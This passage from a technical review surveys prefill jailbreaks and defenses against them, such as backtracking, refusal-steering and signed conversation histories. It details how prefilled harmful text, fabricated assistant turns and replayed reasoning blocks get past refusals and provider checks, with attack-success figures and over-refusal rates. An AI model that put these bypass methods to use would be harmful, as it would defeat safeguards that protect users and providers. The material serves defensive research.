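Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, the model saw only the request. Otherwise it also saw the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ drawn at random from 1 to 100, and had to refuse from there. The loss for these examples is

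$$-\log P(r\mid x,h_{\le k}).$$

To preserve helpfulness, the team mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's own answers and gave them 80 percent of the weight.

| Harmful tokens prefilled | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| Attack success after training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. But all of these prefills are shorter than the longest ones in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* used 500-token prefills to test a version of Gemma-2-9B that had the same kind of training. This version refused between 47 and 61 percent of the time on four benchmarks, while the original model refused at most 1.3 percent of the time. The protection was also fragile, with refusals at a depth of 100 tokens falling from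 90 to 10 percent after 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions.

The training's effect on over-refusal depends on the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports an increase for Llama-2. But Gemma-2-9B refused 14.0 percent of harmless requests with alarming keywords before the training and 12.8 percent after it.

Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, trained models to stop at any point in a harmful answer. They had counted where refusals occurred in 800 attacks on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and found 478 within the first five tokens and two after that. Their loss also uses harmful openings of random length, but adds a term that asks for the word "sorry" at every position:

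$$-\log P(r\mid x,h_{<k})-\sum_t \log P(\text{sorry}\mid x,h_{<t}).$$

A 500-token harmful answer therefore trains the model to stop at 500 different points. The average success rate of six attacks fell from 70.6 to 8.8 percent on LLaMA3-70B and from 79.1 to 8.7 percent on Mistral's 8×7B model. One of the attacks, which removes the chat formatting so that the model just continues a text, succeeded 4 percent of the time against this method and 25 percent against Qi and colleagues' augmentation.

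None of the six attacks starts the assistant turn with harmful text, so these figures are only indirect evidence about prefills. Average helpfulness on LLaMA3-70B fell by half a point, but the tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary instructions, which rarely trigger over-refusal.

### Discarding the harmful text

After such training, the reply still contains the harmful opening, followed by a refusal. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software deletes everything before it from the reply. The deleted text stays in the model's context while it writes the replacement, which may help it avoid producing similar text again.

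The training examples have to contain harmful text followed by a reset, and a careless loss would teach the model to write both. Let $h$ be the harmful opening, $R$ the reset token and $y$ the safe reply. Then

$$-\log P(h,R,y\mid x)=-\log P(h\mid x)-\log P(R,y\mid x,h).$$

Minimizing the first term on the right would make the harmful opening more likely. Zhang and colleagues keep only the second term, so the model reads $h$ as context but never learns to produce it.

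The next stage uses DPO. In some pairs, the preferred reply does include the harmful opening, but so does the rejected one, which continues with more harmful text $h'$. The opening therefore cancels out of the comparison:

$$\log\frac{P(h,R,y\mid x)}{P(h,h'\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(R,y\mid x,h)}{P(h'\mid x,h)}.$$

Other pairs discourage needless resets by ranking an uninterrupted safe reply above one that resets and turns unsafe. This DPO stage was essential. Without an attack, the Llama model reset in 0.2 percent of its replies to harmful requests after supervised training alone and in 49.9 percent after DPO.

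Backtracking cut the success rate of attacks using a short affirmative prefill from 85.0 to 2.6 percent on Llama-3-8B and from 50.4 to 11.6 percent on Gemma-2-2B, relative to baseline models trained on the same data without it. Zhang and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack around the defense, searching for a prompt that produces harmful text and suppresses the reset at every token. It succeeded 21.0 percent of the time on Llama and 27.5 percent on Gemma, compared with 73.0 and 82.0 percent on the baseline models. An existing attack with long, readable prompts succeeded more often, at 37 and 60 percent, perhaps because the training data contained nothing like them.

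Many resets were false alarms. The backtracking model reset on half of the harmful requests, but the baseline Llama gave unsafe answers to only about 5 percent of them. A false alarm delays the response, but the user can still get an answer. On the safety tests, the first useful text arrived about a second later and throughput fell by 12 percent. The models almost never reset on other tasks.

The defense also depends on the software that runs the model. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't write the reset token or change its probability. A provider can enforce this on its own servers, but someone who runs an open-weight model can forbid the token.

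Later methods discard less of the response. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that it is wasteful to throw away pages of text because of one toxic sentence, and lets the model return to any point and replace only the unsafe passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation and then step back by a stated amount, to avoid rewriting the whole segment. Such edits suit an accidental lapse better than a reply to a harmful request, which usually contains nothing worth keeping.

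### Overriding inserted reasoning

In a model that reasons before it answers, a harmful response can begin in the reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, poorly aligned model and had larger models continue it. The share of safe answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled model fell from 72 to 35 percent.

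RECAP addresses this with reinforcement learning on flawed reasoning. Some harmful requests come with inserted unsafe reasoning from another model, and some harmless requests come with inserted reasoning from a model that refuses too much. The reward depends on the final answer, and the loss covers only the tokens after the insertion, so the model scores well only if it departs from the inserted reasoning. The harmless requests are included because, if only harmful requests had inserted reasoning, a model could learn to refuse whenever its reasoning began strangely.

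Peng and colleagues tested RECAP on two DeepSeek-distilled models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without insertions, RECAP raised average safety scores by 12.3 percent on plainly harmful requests and 21.0 percent on jailbreaks. It also raised helpfulness by 7.8 percent on harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals. The team reports that the models stayed safe under two adaptive attacks it designed, including repeated attempts to override the reasoning.

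Struppek and colleagues saw several open-weight models produce harmful reasoning and then refuse. Rewarding only the final answer does not discourage this, so *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also rewards safe reasoning. However, it uses the same procedure to make prefills for training and evaluation, which makes the test easier than one with unfamiliar prefills.

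Defenses against other jailbreaks don't reliably carry over to prefills. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method meant for attacks in the user's prompt and also tests it against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Average attack success across five models fell from 49.6 to 21.7 percent, but on Llama3-8B it remained between 83.5 and 87.5 percent.

### A new turn marker at any depth

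*Any-Depth Alignment* uses the harmfulness signal that appears at a newly inserted assistant marker, without changing the model's weights. At regular intervals, the software creates a branch of the reply that reuses its KV cache, then adds the marker to the branch. One version, called rethinking, lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the marker and checks them for a refusal. The other runs a linear classifier on the activations at the marker. If the model refuses or the classifier detects harm, the software ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the branch and the original reply continues unchanged.

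The harmful prefills ranged from dozens of tokens to 2,500. With the classifier, refusal rates stayed near 100 percent at every prefill length across open-weight Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. Rethinking depends more on how well the model can already refuse. With rethinking, Gemma-2-9B refused 79 to 94 percent of the time after 500-token prefills, while a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training did worse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 percent of the time after a 100-token prefill. With rethinking, it refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 tokens. The classifier needs access to activations, so outsiders can't use it on Claude.

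Each classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the reply's length. A separate guard model takes almost half a second to read a 10,000-token reply. On Gemma-2-9B, the classifier flagged 0.4 percent of harmless requests with alarming keywords, while Rethinking flagged 6.2 percent. The classifier also flagged at most 1.8 percent of items on each of seven ordinary benchmarks. A few harmful tokens can still reach the user before a check stops the reply.

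The classifier might have learned to recognize the style of the jailbroken GPT model that produced both its harmful training examples and the test prefills, since its harmless examples came from other collections. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) provides an independent check, because its long prefills came from a modified Gemma model. The published classifier for Llama-3.1-8B still held attack success to 0.3 percent or less on these prefills, so style can't explain much of its performance.

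The classifier also reduced the success rate of four standard prompt attacks on Gemma-2-9B from more than 50 percent to 2 percent. These attacks were not designed to evade the classifier, and an attacker who optimized against it might do better.

### Restoring the refusal from before the prefill

*Any-Depth Alignment* has the model make a new judgment after the harmful text. J-Anchor, the method in Yang and colleagues' paper, instead uses the judgment the model formed before that text. The anchor is the token that names the assistant's role, between the user's request and the prefill. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the prefill can't change the activations at the anchor.

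The team reads those activations with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in the middle of the network will affect the words the model produces. It derives a set of refusal directions from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness direction from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". It expresses the refusal and harmfulness scores in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Both scores fall as the model reads a harmful prefill, but only the refusal score falls all the way to that average.

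Let $R_i$ be the score on refusal direction $i$ at the anchor and $H$ the harmfulness score there. At each layer where it intervenes, J-Anchor works as follows:

1. It takes the larger of the main refusal score and the harmfulness score in three chosen layers and averages the results. If the average is 0.75 or less, it leaves the whole reply alone.
2. It sets a target $T_i=\rho\max(R_i,H)$ for each refusal direction, where $\rho$ is 2 or 3 depending on the model.
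3. At every prefilled token, it compares the current score $z_i$ with the target and adds enough of the direction to make up any shortfall.
4. While the model generates, it does the same, but only when $z_i$ has fallen below $R_i$.

With the invented values $R_i=1.5$, $H=2$ and $\rho=3$, the target is 6, so a prefilled token with a score of 0.4 gets a push of 5.6 standard deviations. A generated token with a score of 2 gets none, because it is still above 1.5. Yang and colleagues describe this as restoring the refusal, but the method strengthens it well beyond its original level. The target here is four times the refusal score before the attack.

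The next table gives attack success on 313 harmful requests without and with J-Anchor. The short prefill is the same affirmative opening for every request, and the long prefill is the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer to that request.

| Model | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% → 0.3% | 91.7% → 0.0% |
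| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% → 3.8% | 90.7% → 11.5% |

Longer prefills are stronger attacks on an undefended model, but they also give J-Anchor more tokens to correct. Only Qwen3-8B did clearly worse with the long prefill.

The choice of direction matters in most of these models. When the team pushed along random directions, 34.5 to 49.5 percent of short prefills still succeeded on the Llama and Qwen models. On Gemma, random directions reduced prefill success to 0.3 percent, so the Gemma result is not evidence that the intervention restored refusal in particular. The Jacobian lens may also matter less than the anchor. With long prefills, a refusal direction computed from ordinary activations did almost as well on three models, where 1.6 to 4.5 percent of prefills succeeded, although the team had tuned that variant on the test benchmarks.

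*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) offers separate evidence that early intervention works. Restoring the model's own refusal state in an attacked reply raised refusals to 74 percent, while a random change of the same size did nothing. The intervention worked in the first half of the response but had almost no effect in the second. *Any-Depth Alignment* can succeed much later, probably because its marker opens a new turn.

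Yang and colleagues do not report any adaptive attacks or measurements of delay. If the request looks harmless, the scores stay low and J-Anchor never switches on. J-Anchor also does not protect against a fabricated earlier turn, because that text comes before the anchor and can change the scores there. *Any-Depth Alignment* evaluates the harmful text itself, so a disguised request should be less of a problem for it.

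### Over-refusal depends on the judge

Yang and colleagues compared the two defenses on the harmless requests with alarming keywords. They used WildGuard, a safety classifier, and DeepSeek-Flash, a general language model, as judges.

| Over-refusal, WildGuard → DeepSeek-Flash | No defense | Any-Depth classifier | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% → 6.8% | 8.4% → 6.8% | 7.6% → 7.2% |
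| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% → 9.2% | 60.4% → 12.8% | 16.0% → 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% → 4.4% | 40.8% → 4.8% | 6.4% → 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% → 2.8% | 21.2% → 3.2% | 5.6% → 5.2% |

J-Anchor causes far less over-refusal than the Any-Depth classifier on three of the four models when WildGuard is the judge, but the classifier does slightly better on all four when DeepSeek-Flash is the judge. The judges may disagree about unfinished answers. When the classifier stops a helpful reply halfway, one judge may label the fragment a refusal while the other may count it as an attempt to help.

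The mathematics scores suggest that such interruptions did happen. With the classifier, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 92 to 80 percent on one set of problems, and Gemma 4's fell from 94 to 85 percent on another. Yang and colleagues had to train the classifiers for these two models themselves. The published classifier for Llama did not lower accuracy. J-Anchor kept all scores within three points of the undefended model's.

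Both papers measured over-refusal without a prefill, so their results can't show how often a defense would interfere with a harmless prefill, such as the opening of a table. J-Anchor should do well on a test of this, because it decides before the prefill begins whether to intervene.

### Harmful content or foreign authorship

All of these defenses respond to signs of harm or refusal, and none checks whether the model wrote the text. This helps when a model starts a harmful reply by itself, as sometimes happens. When Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with no attack, the baseline Llama model gave unsafe answers to 14.4 percent of harmful requests and the backtracking model to 2.8 percent. A defense that detected only inserted text would have missed all of these unsafe answers. But a defense that responds only to harm will miss an inserted falsehood about a prime number.

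Training could still accidentally teach a model to rely on who wrote the text. In RECAP, all of the inserted reasoning comes from other models and leads toward the wrong response. A model could earn the reward by judging the request, or by recognizing another model's reasoning and doing the opposite of what it suggests. The gains on requests without insertions suggest that at least part of the improvement comes from judging the request. A direct test would be to insert correct reasoning from another model. If the trained model overrode that too, it would be reacting to the source. The Any-Depth classifier is less likely to have learned to rely on authorship, because both its harmful and harmless training examples came from outside the tested model.

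The evidence gives little reason to rely on authorship alone. Training models to disown prefilled replies tended to make them more compliant, and the warning that helped Claude Opus 4.5 resist insertions also made it reject some of its own answers. A defense that refused whenever it detected inserted text would also break ordinary uses of prefill. A more promising design would use suspected insertion to lower the threshold of a harm check, so that inserted text gets closer scrutiny but doesn't trigger a refusal by itself.

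## Signing and storing assistant messages

A model has to infer from the text who wrote an assistant turn, but the provider can check, because its own servers generated every genuine reply. It can keep a copy of each reply to compare with what comes back, or attach a code that nobody else can produce and verify it when the reply returns. Both methods work no matter how well an outsider imitates the model.

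### How a message authentication code works

The code in question is a message authentication code, or MAC. The provider holds a secret key $K$. When the model finishes a reply, the server combines the key, the reply and a hash of everything before it into a short tag. A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint of a text, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same one. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th message together with its role, then

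$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad t_i=\mathrm{MAC}_K(h_{i-1},x_i),$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the conversation before message $i$ and $t_i$ is the tag. The client stores the tag with the reply and sends both back on the next turn. The server then recomputes the tag from what it received and compares the two. It doesn't have to store the conversation, only the key.

A toy version shows the steps. Let the key be the pair 37 and 58, let the number 22 stand for the hash of the question "What's 2+2?" and let 4 stand for the answer. The tag is the remainder after division by 101:

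$$37\times22+58\times4=1046\equiv 36 \pmod{101}.$$

If someone changes the answer to 5, the server computes 94, which doesn't match the 36 that came with the reply. If someone keeps the answer but changes the question so that its hash is 31, the server computes 66, which doesn't match either. This toy scheme would be useless in practice, since a guess succeeds once in 101 tries and two tags are usually enough to work out the key. With a real 128-bit tag, a guess succeeds about once in $3.4\times10^{38}$ tries.

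An outsider can copy a reply and its tag, but the tag is valid only for the same words after the same history. Suppose the server tagged the model's answers "4." to the first question and "4.5." to a second question about 9 / 2. If an outsider replaced "4." with "4.5." and its tag, the tag would be invalid because it was made for a different history.

| What the client sends back | Tag on "4." | Tag on "4.5." |
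|---|---|---|
| Everything unchanged | Valid | Valid |
| "4." changed to "5." | Invalid | Invalid |
| Second question changed | Valid | Invalid |
| First exchange deleted | Not sent | Invalid |
| "4.5." and its tag spliced into another conversation | Not sent | Invalid |
| Conversation cut off after "4." | Valid | Not sent |
| Whole conversation replayed from another account | Valid | Valid |

If the tag covered the reply but not the hash, "4.5." would remain valid after any question. Even with the hash, the server can't use the tags to detect that someone has cut a conversation short, because the shorter version did exist earlier. To detect a replay from another account, the server has to include the account in the tag's input.

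The server must also reject assistant messages without a tag, or at least treat them differently, since otherwise an outsider can leave the tag off. It must tag only the tokens that the model sampled, because tagging a whole turn that began with a prefill would certify the outsider's words as the model's.

### Keeping the history on the server

A provider can avoid tags by storing the conversation on its own servers. The client then sends only its new message and an identifier, so it can't change an old reply.

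Microsoft (2025) proposed both signed histories and server-side storage after publishing its Context Compliance Attack, which exploits chat systems that accept any history the client sends. The researchers tried the attack on 11 sensitive tasks with five trials each, and SecurityWeek reports that it worked on the first trial for most of them. The researchers say Copilot and ChatGPT aren't susceptible because they keep the conversation on their servers.

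Stored history proves authorship only for the replies that the server added to it. If a client can start a stored conversation with its own messages, including some under the assistant role, the server will store those fabricated turns too. Storage is also often temporary. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic launched message threads, a beta feature that keeps conversations on its server to make requests smaller and faster. The server deletes these conversations within an hour of their last use, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A client that resumes a conversation the next day has to supply the history itself again.

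Neither method helps much with open-weight models. Microsoft says that users with system access can manipulate the input freely unless developers redesign the model's input to accommodate signatures. Even with that redesign, a model running on someone's own computer would have to produce tags for its new replies there, so the computer's owner would have access to the signing key.

### From signed reasoning to preserved thinking

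Anthropic applies this kind of check to Claude's reasoning. The API returns the reasoning as an encrypted thinking block, which the client sends back on later turns. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, the full reasoning is in the block's signature field, according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. In 2025, the signature verified only that Claude had generated the block.

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green found that changing the protected parts of a block from Anthropic or OpenAI caused an error, but that both companies accepted an unmodified block replayed in a different session and even from a different account. In one of his tests, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a number in one session, and the same number appeared in the output of another session that had received the encrypted block, so the model could evidently read replayed reasoning. Green inferred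 that each company was probably using a single global key, and advised them to make blocks unusable outside the session and account that produced them. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in the replays.

Green also concluded that Anthropic's "signature" isn't strictly a digital signature, which anyone could verify with a public key. A MAC is enough because Anthropic both creates and checks it. The exact design can only be inferred, since no provider had published a detailed description as of July 2026, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026).

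With Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, Anthropic made each thinking block valid only if the system prompt, tools and earlier messages, which together make up the prefix, stay the same. Anthropic calls this preserved thinking. The next table gives the main rules from its technical guide.

| Change between two requests | Later thinking blocks |
|---|---|
| New messages at the end | Valid |
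| Different settings, such as the maximum length of the reply | Valid |
| Old content summarized or removed by Anthropic's server | Valid |
| The oldest thinking blocks removed | Valid |
| A thinking block removed from the middle | Invalid |
| An earlier message edited, moved or deleted | Invalid |
| The system prompt edited | Invalid |
| A tool renamed or edited | Invalid |

Thinking blocks aren't part of the prefix, but each one records the block before it, so a gap in the middle invalidates everything after it. For a linked image, the check covers the file's contents, not its address. The link can therefore change if the image stays the same, but a link that always shows the latest screenshot causes a problem because the image changes.

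Many of these edits are innocent. A program that writes the current time into its system prompt on every request invalidates all the thinking in the conversation. A program that adds a short reminder to a message and deletes the reminder a turn later invalidates only the thinking after that message.

### An error or a dropped block

When the prefix doesn't match, the API by default rejects the request with an error that identifies the first failing block. A developer can instead have the API drop that block and every thinking block after it. For example, if a conversation has five thinking blocks and someone edits a message between the second and the third, the API drops the last three. The request then succeeds, and the response lists the dropped blocks.

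Anthropic recommends returning an error when only a bug could cause a mismatch, so that the developer finds the bug in testing. Dropping keeps the conversation going, but Claude may have to work things out again. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* warns that dropping can significantly increase output tokens and suggests it only as a stopgap.

The API also checks whether the current model can read the block. If it can't, the API drops the block, whichever option the developer has chosen.

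Anthropic introduced enforcement in stages. On Fable 5.1, the check applies by default only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. The same cutoff applies to Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which were released between September 22 and October 7. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, the check applies to every account. Anthropic says it started with new accounts because they have the highest concentration of abuse related to distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

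Older accounts can opt in to the check on models where it isn't yet compulsory. If they don't, a mismatched block still reaches the model unchanged. Since September 14, developers have been able to log these mismatches to find out how often their software edits history before they turn the check on.

On four of the models (Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2), a thinking block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account. If another account sends the block, the API drops it without returning an error. This is close to what Green recommended.

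### Why Anthropic made the change

One of Anthropic's two reasons, given in the technical guide, is that reasoning produced under one set of instructions shouldn't be replayable under another, possibly adversarial set. A plan that was sensible under the original system prompt could mean something different under a new one, and it would appear in the model's own reasoning.

Anthropic's support article emphasizes the risk of distillation. A user could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to reveal the reasoning that the encryption was supposed to hide. Someone running thousands of fake accounts could collect this reasoning and train another model on it. Anthropic argues that such a model could inherit Claude's capabilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development.

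The two explanations are related, because replaying a block under new instructions can also be a way to extract it. Neither explanation involves helping Claude recognize its own turns.

### Why the visible text is still unauthenticated

The check applies only when a request contains thinking blocks, so the API accepts an edited history if the client removes all of them. Anthropic documents this and recommends removing the blocks as a fix for software that rewrites old messages. It forbids clients from keeping a thinking block after changing the text before it. Clients may still include assistant messages that Claude didn't write.

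A valid thinking block shows that the conversation before it hasn't changed since Claude produced the block, but not that Claude wrote the earlier assistant turns. Suppose a client starts a conversation with the fabricated answer "5." to "What's 2+2?" and then asks a new question. No thinking block follows the false answer yet, so the API has nothing to check. Claude responds, and the signature on its new thinking block covers a history that contains "5.". The block then stays valid if the client leaves the false answer in place, but correcting it to "4." makes the block invalid.

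The most recent answer also lacks this protection. Claude writes its thinking before its answer, so the answer isn't in any block's prefix until another block follows it.

Legitimate software can remove thinking blocks, for instance when it shortens a long conversation, so a model or monitor that treated missing reasoning as a sign of tampering would raise many false alarms.

To authenticate visible text, the provider would have to tag the text itself and decide what to do with untagged turns. Rejecting them would end the legitimate use of fabricated turns. The provider could instead accept them, mark them with a control token that clients can't write, and train the model to interpret that token. The model could then identify outside turns without recognizing their style, although it would still need to learn how much weight to give them.

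### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's Responses API can store responses on the server. For clients that don't want this, or that belong to an organization with a zero-data-retention agreement, OpenAI can return the reasoning in encrypted form for the client to send back. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* recommends passing earlier reasoning back because it improves performance and lowers cost.

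Reports differ on where OpenAI's encrypted reasoning will work. In Green's tests, blocks worked in other accounts and even with other OpenAI models. But *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes failures in February 2026 at LiteLLM, whose software distributes requests among model providers. When a follow-up request used the API key of another organization or cloud region, OpenAI's interface rejected the encrypted reasoning with an error message that referred to an organization identifier. Perhaps the check wasn't the same on every route, or it didn't cover the difference between Green's two accounts.

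Google's equivalent is the thought signature, an encrypted representation of Gemini's reasoning. Google's *Thought signatures* compares it to a saved state that lets the model resume after a tool returns a result. With Gemini 3 models, the API returns an error if the current turn contains a tool call and the client leaves out the signature. If the turn is ordinary text, leaving it out causes no error, but the answer may be worse.

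Google also documents an exception for tool calls that its API didn't generate, such as those in a history from another company's model. Google describes the exception as a last resort because using it makes the model perform worse. The exception suggests that the requirement is mainly meant to preserve reasoning, since a strict test of authorship would reject such calls.

Thought signatures are tied to the conversation, the model and the customer's project. If a client edits an earlier turn or changes the tools, Google leaves the mismatched reasoning out of the model's context without reporting an error. This is Google's standard behavior, and it resembles Anthropic's option to drop blocks. A damaged signature does cause an error. As with Claude, visible text can remain after the reasoning is dropped, so a thought signature doesn't authenticate a whole Gemini reply.

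### Costs for privacy, portability and editing

A server that stores conversations holds data that a customer may not want it to keep, whereas a signed history can stay with the client. But a provider that uses signing may still retain data. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 use signed blocks, and both require 30-day data retention unless Anthropic expressly agrees otherwise.

Encrypted reasoning can contain private information that people can't see when they inspect a transcript. This is another reason Anthropic limits some blocks to one account, since a leaked transcript then reveals less. If Green is right about the global keys, one key would protect the reasoning of every customer of a company, including those with zero-retention agreements. Encryption also doesn't hide the length of the reasoning, which in Green's experiments could reveal secrets that the model had been instructed not to disclose.

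Binding a block to its origin makes conversations harder to move. Several Claude models can't read reasoning from Anthropic's Fable 5.2, although it can read theirs, so a conversation that switches back to one of them loses Fable 5.2's reasoning. In January 2026, an unintended restriction caused conversations that moved between Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex to fail with signature errors for several hours. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix the platforms until the company had fixed the problem.

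In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a user reports that the API doesn't return encrypted reasoning for responses it has stored. The user wanted a portable copy in order to move a conversation to another project or resume it after 30 days.

Software that edits its own conversation history has to change most. Coding agents often summarize old turns and keep the recent ones word for word, but under preserved thinking, the reasoning in those recent turns no longer matches the shortened history. Anthropic therefore lets developers make common changes without rewriting the history, such as adding a system message mid-conversation or withdrawing a tool from a certain point onward. Since September 14, developers can also have the API summarize a conversation and return the summary as a signed block, which replaces the old messages in later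 requests. The reasoning in the recent turns can then remain valid. Keeping the prefix unchanged also lets the server reuse its earlier computation, which makes requests faster and cheaper.

### Genuine text can still be harmful

A valid tag on a reply shows that the provider's system generated the reply in a particular context, but not that the reply is true. If GPT-4 wrongly answers that 10733 isn't prime, a tag on that answer is still valid, and the false statement can lead to more errors on the next turn.

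The tag also doesn't show that the model would usually have given that answer. A user can request many replies to the same message and continue from whichever one suits them. With enough tries, even a model that rarely complies with a harmful request will probably do so at least once, and that reply's tag is as valid as any other. Limiting repeated attempts would help, but a better MAC wouldn't. A user can also ask the model to repeat a sentence word for word, so that the model produces text the user chose.

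Signing assistant turns also leaves other parts of the conversation open to attack. Ye and colleagues put their imitation reasoning into user messages. No assistant turn was forged, so authenticating those turns would not have stopped the attack. If the user's message is part of the hashed prefix, the tag on the next reply also protects the malicious text from later changes.

A provider should be careful about telling a model that its earlier turns are verified. Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to judge actions in their own turns leniently, and a label confirming authorship might make a model even less likely to criticize its earlier work. It is safer for a model to distrust unverified turns than to skip the harm check on verified ones.

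## What prefill is used for, and what closing it costs

A provider can also stop outsiders from starting the model's reply by rejecting any request that ends in an assistant message. Anthropic did this in February 2026, after long recommending prefill to its customers. The ban blocks prefill attacks, but it also removes a tool that developers and researchers used for harmless purposes.

### Harmless uses

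Prefill is most commonly used to make a model return only the requested output, and one character can be enough. In an example from Anthropic's guide to prefilling, a program wants a product's name, size, price and color as JSON, a data format whose objects begin with a brace. Without a prefill, Claude puts the data in a code block between an introduction and an offer of help, and the program has to remove everything but the data. If the reply already begins with the brace, Claude returns only the data. A prefill such as "Here is the requested summary:" works similarly, because the reply already has an introduction.

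The guide also uses prefill to keep a character consistent. After 50 turns as Sherlock Holmes, Claude responds to a photograph of a muddy shoe "as an AI assistant". When the reply is prefilled with the detective's name in brackets, Claude answers in character. These are illustrations, and the guide doesn't measure how often the technique works.

Programs also used prefill to resume an interrupted answer. If a length limit stops a reply at "The Eiffel Tower is in Par", the program can send that text back and have the model continue with "is".

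Other uses come closer to dictating what the model says. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, an older version of the guide, listed steerability as a benefit. The code sample in Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* starts a reply in which Claude picks green as its favorite color and stops after "because", so Claude has to justify a preference that the programmer chose. Developers also used prefill to get past unnecessary refusals. This works the same way as an attack and differs only in whether the model should have refused.

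For researchers, prefill makes rare events cheap to study. Suppose a model makes a certain arithmetic slip in one reply out of 10,000, and a researcher wants to know how often it corrects the slip. Collecting 100 natural cases would take about a million replies, whereas prefilling the slip takes 100. If the model leaves 30 of them uncorrected, the estimated rate of uncorrected slips in ordinary use is

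$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 0.3=0.003\%.$$

The prefill provides only the 0.3. The researcher must measure the first factor from natural replies, and the estimate depends on the model responding to the inserted slip as it would to its own.

### How Anthropic closed the last turn

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, it stated in one sentence of the release notes that the model doesn't support prefilling, and gave no reason. It had given no warning in the notes for the preceding months. But existing programs kept working until their developers switched to a newer model.

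Starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview, a request that ends in a partial assistant message returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Earlier models still accept prefills, and developers can still put assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. Of the 16 models the guide lists as current, only Claude Haiku 4.5 is old enough to accept a prefill.

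The guide says models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses no longer require prefill. This explanation doesn't mention attacks, and it tells us more about why customers can manage without prefill than about why Anthropic removed it. A technical conflict with reasoning doesn't fully explain the removal either. Prefill never worked with Claude's extended thinking, and several newer models always think. But Opus 5 also rejects prefills, even though Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that developers can turn off its thinking at most effort settings.

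The ban broke some programs that apparently weren't trying to prefill anything. *Bug*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, describes Claude sessions in the coding tool Antigravity that ran normally for several turns and then failed. The user who posted it suspected that the software had left an assistant message at the end of the history. The error message another user posted in *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* states the rule: "The conversation must end with a user message."

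Developers of agent software got around the restriction by adding a user message. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes an update that does this whenever the history would otherwise end with an assistant message. Mastra's *PrefillErrorHandler* adds the user message "continue" after the error occurs, then tries again. Both methods turn the unfinished text into a completed assistant turn, so the model begins a new reply. Mastra's software keeps the added message in the stored history but hides it from the user, who therefore sees a different conversation from the one the model reads.

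### Other providers

Other providers differ in whether they accept prefills. In *OpenAI Raw Prompting/Response Prefixing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user building a benchmark asked for a prefill feature, and another user replied that the newer chat models didn't support one. A forum reply is weaker evidence than OpenAI's own documentation would be. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted prefills when Wang and colleagues tested them.

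A request that ends in an assistant message is ambiguous, because the software could continue that message or treat it as finished and start another. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* documents a flag that makes the server continue it. The page lists DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic as supporting this, though for Anthropic it can now apply only to older models. Providers' restrictions on prefill don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

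### What the substitutes replace

Anthropic suggests a substitute for most uses of prefill. The last column of the table shows what a developer still loses.

| Use of prefill | Substitute | What the substitute doesn't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a format | Structured outputs, or a tool with a list of allowed labels | Formats that a schema can't describe |
| Skip a preamble | An instruction in the system prompt | A guarantee, so software may still have to remove some introductions |
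| Keep a character | A reminder in the user's turn | A reply that has already begun in character |
| Resume an answer | A user message that quotes where the answer stopped | An exact continuation |
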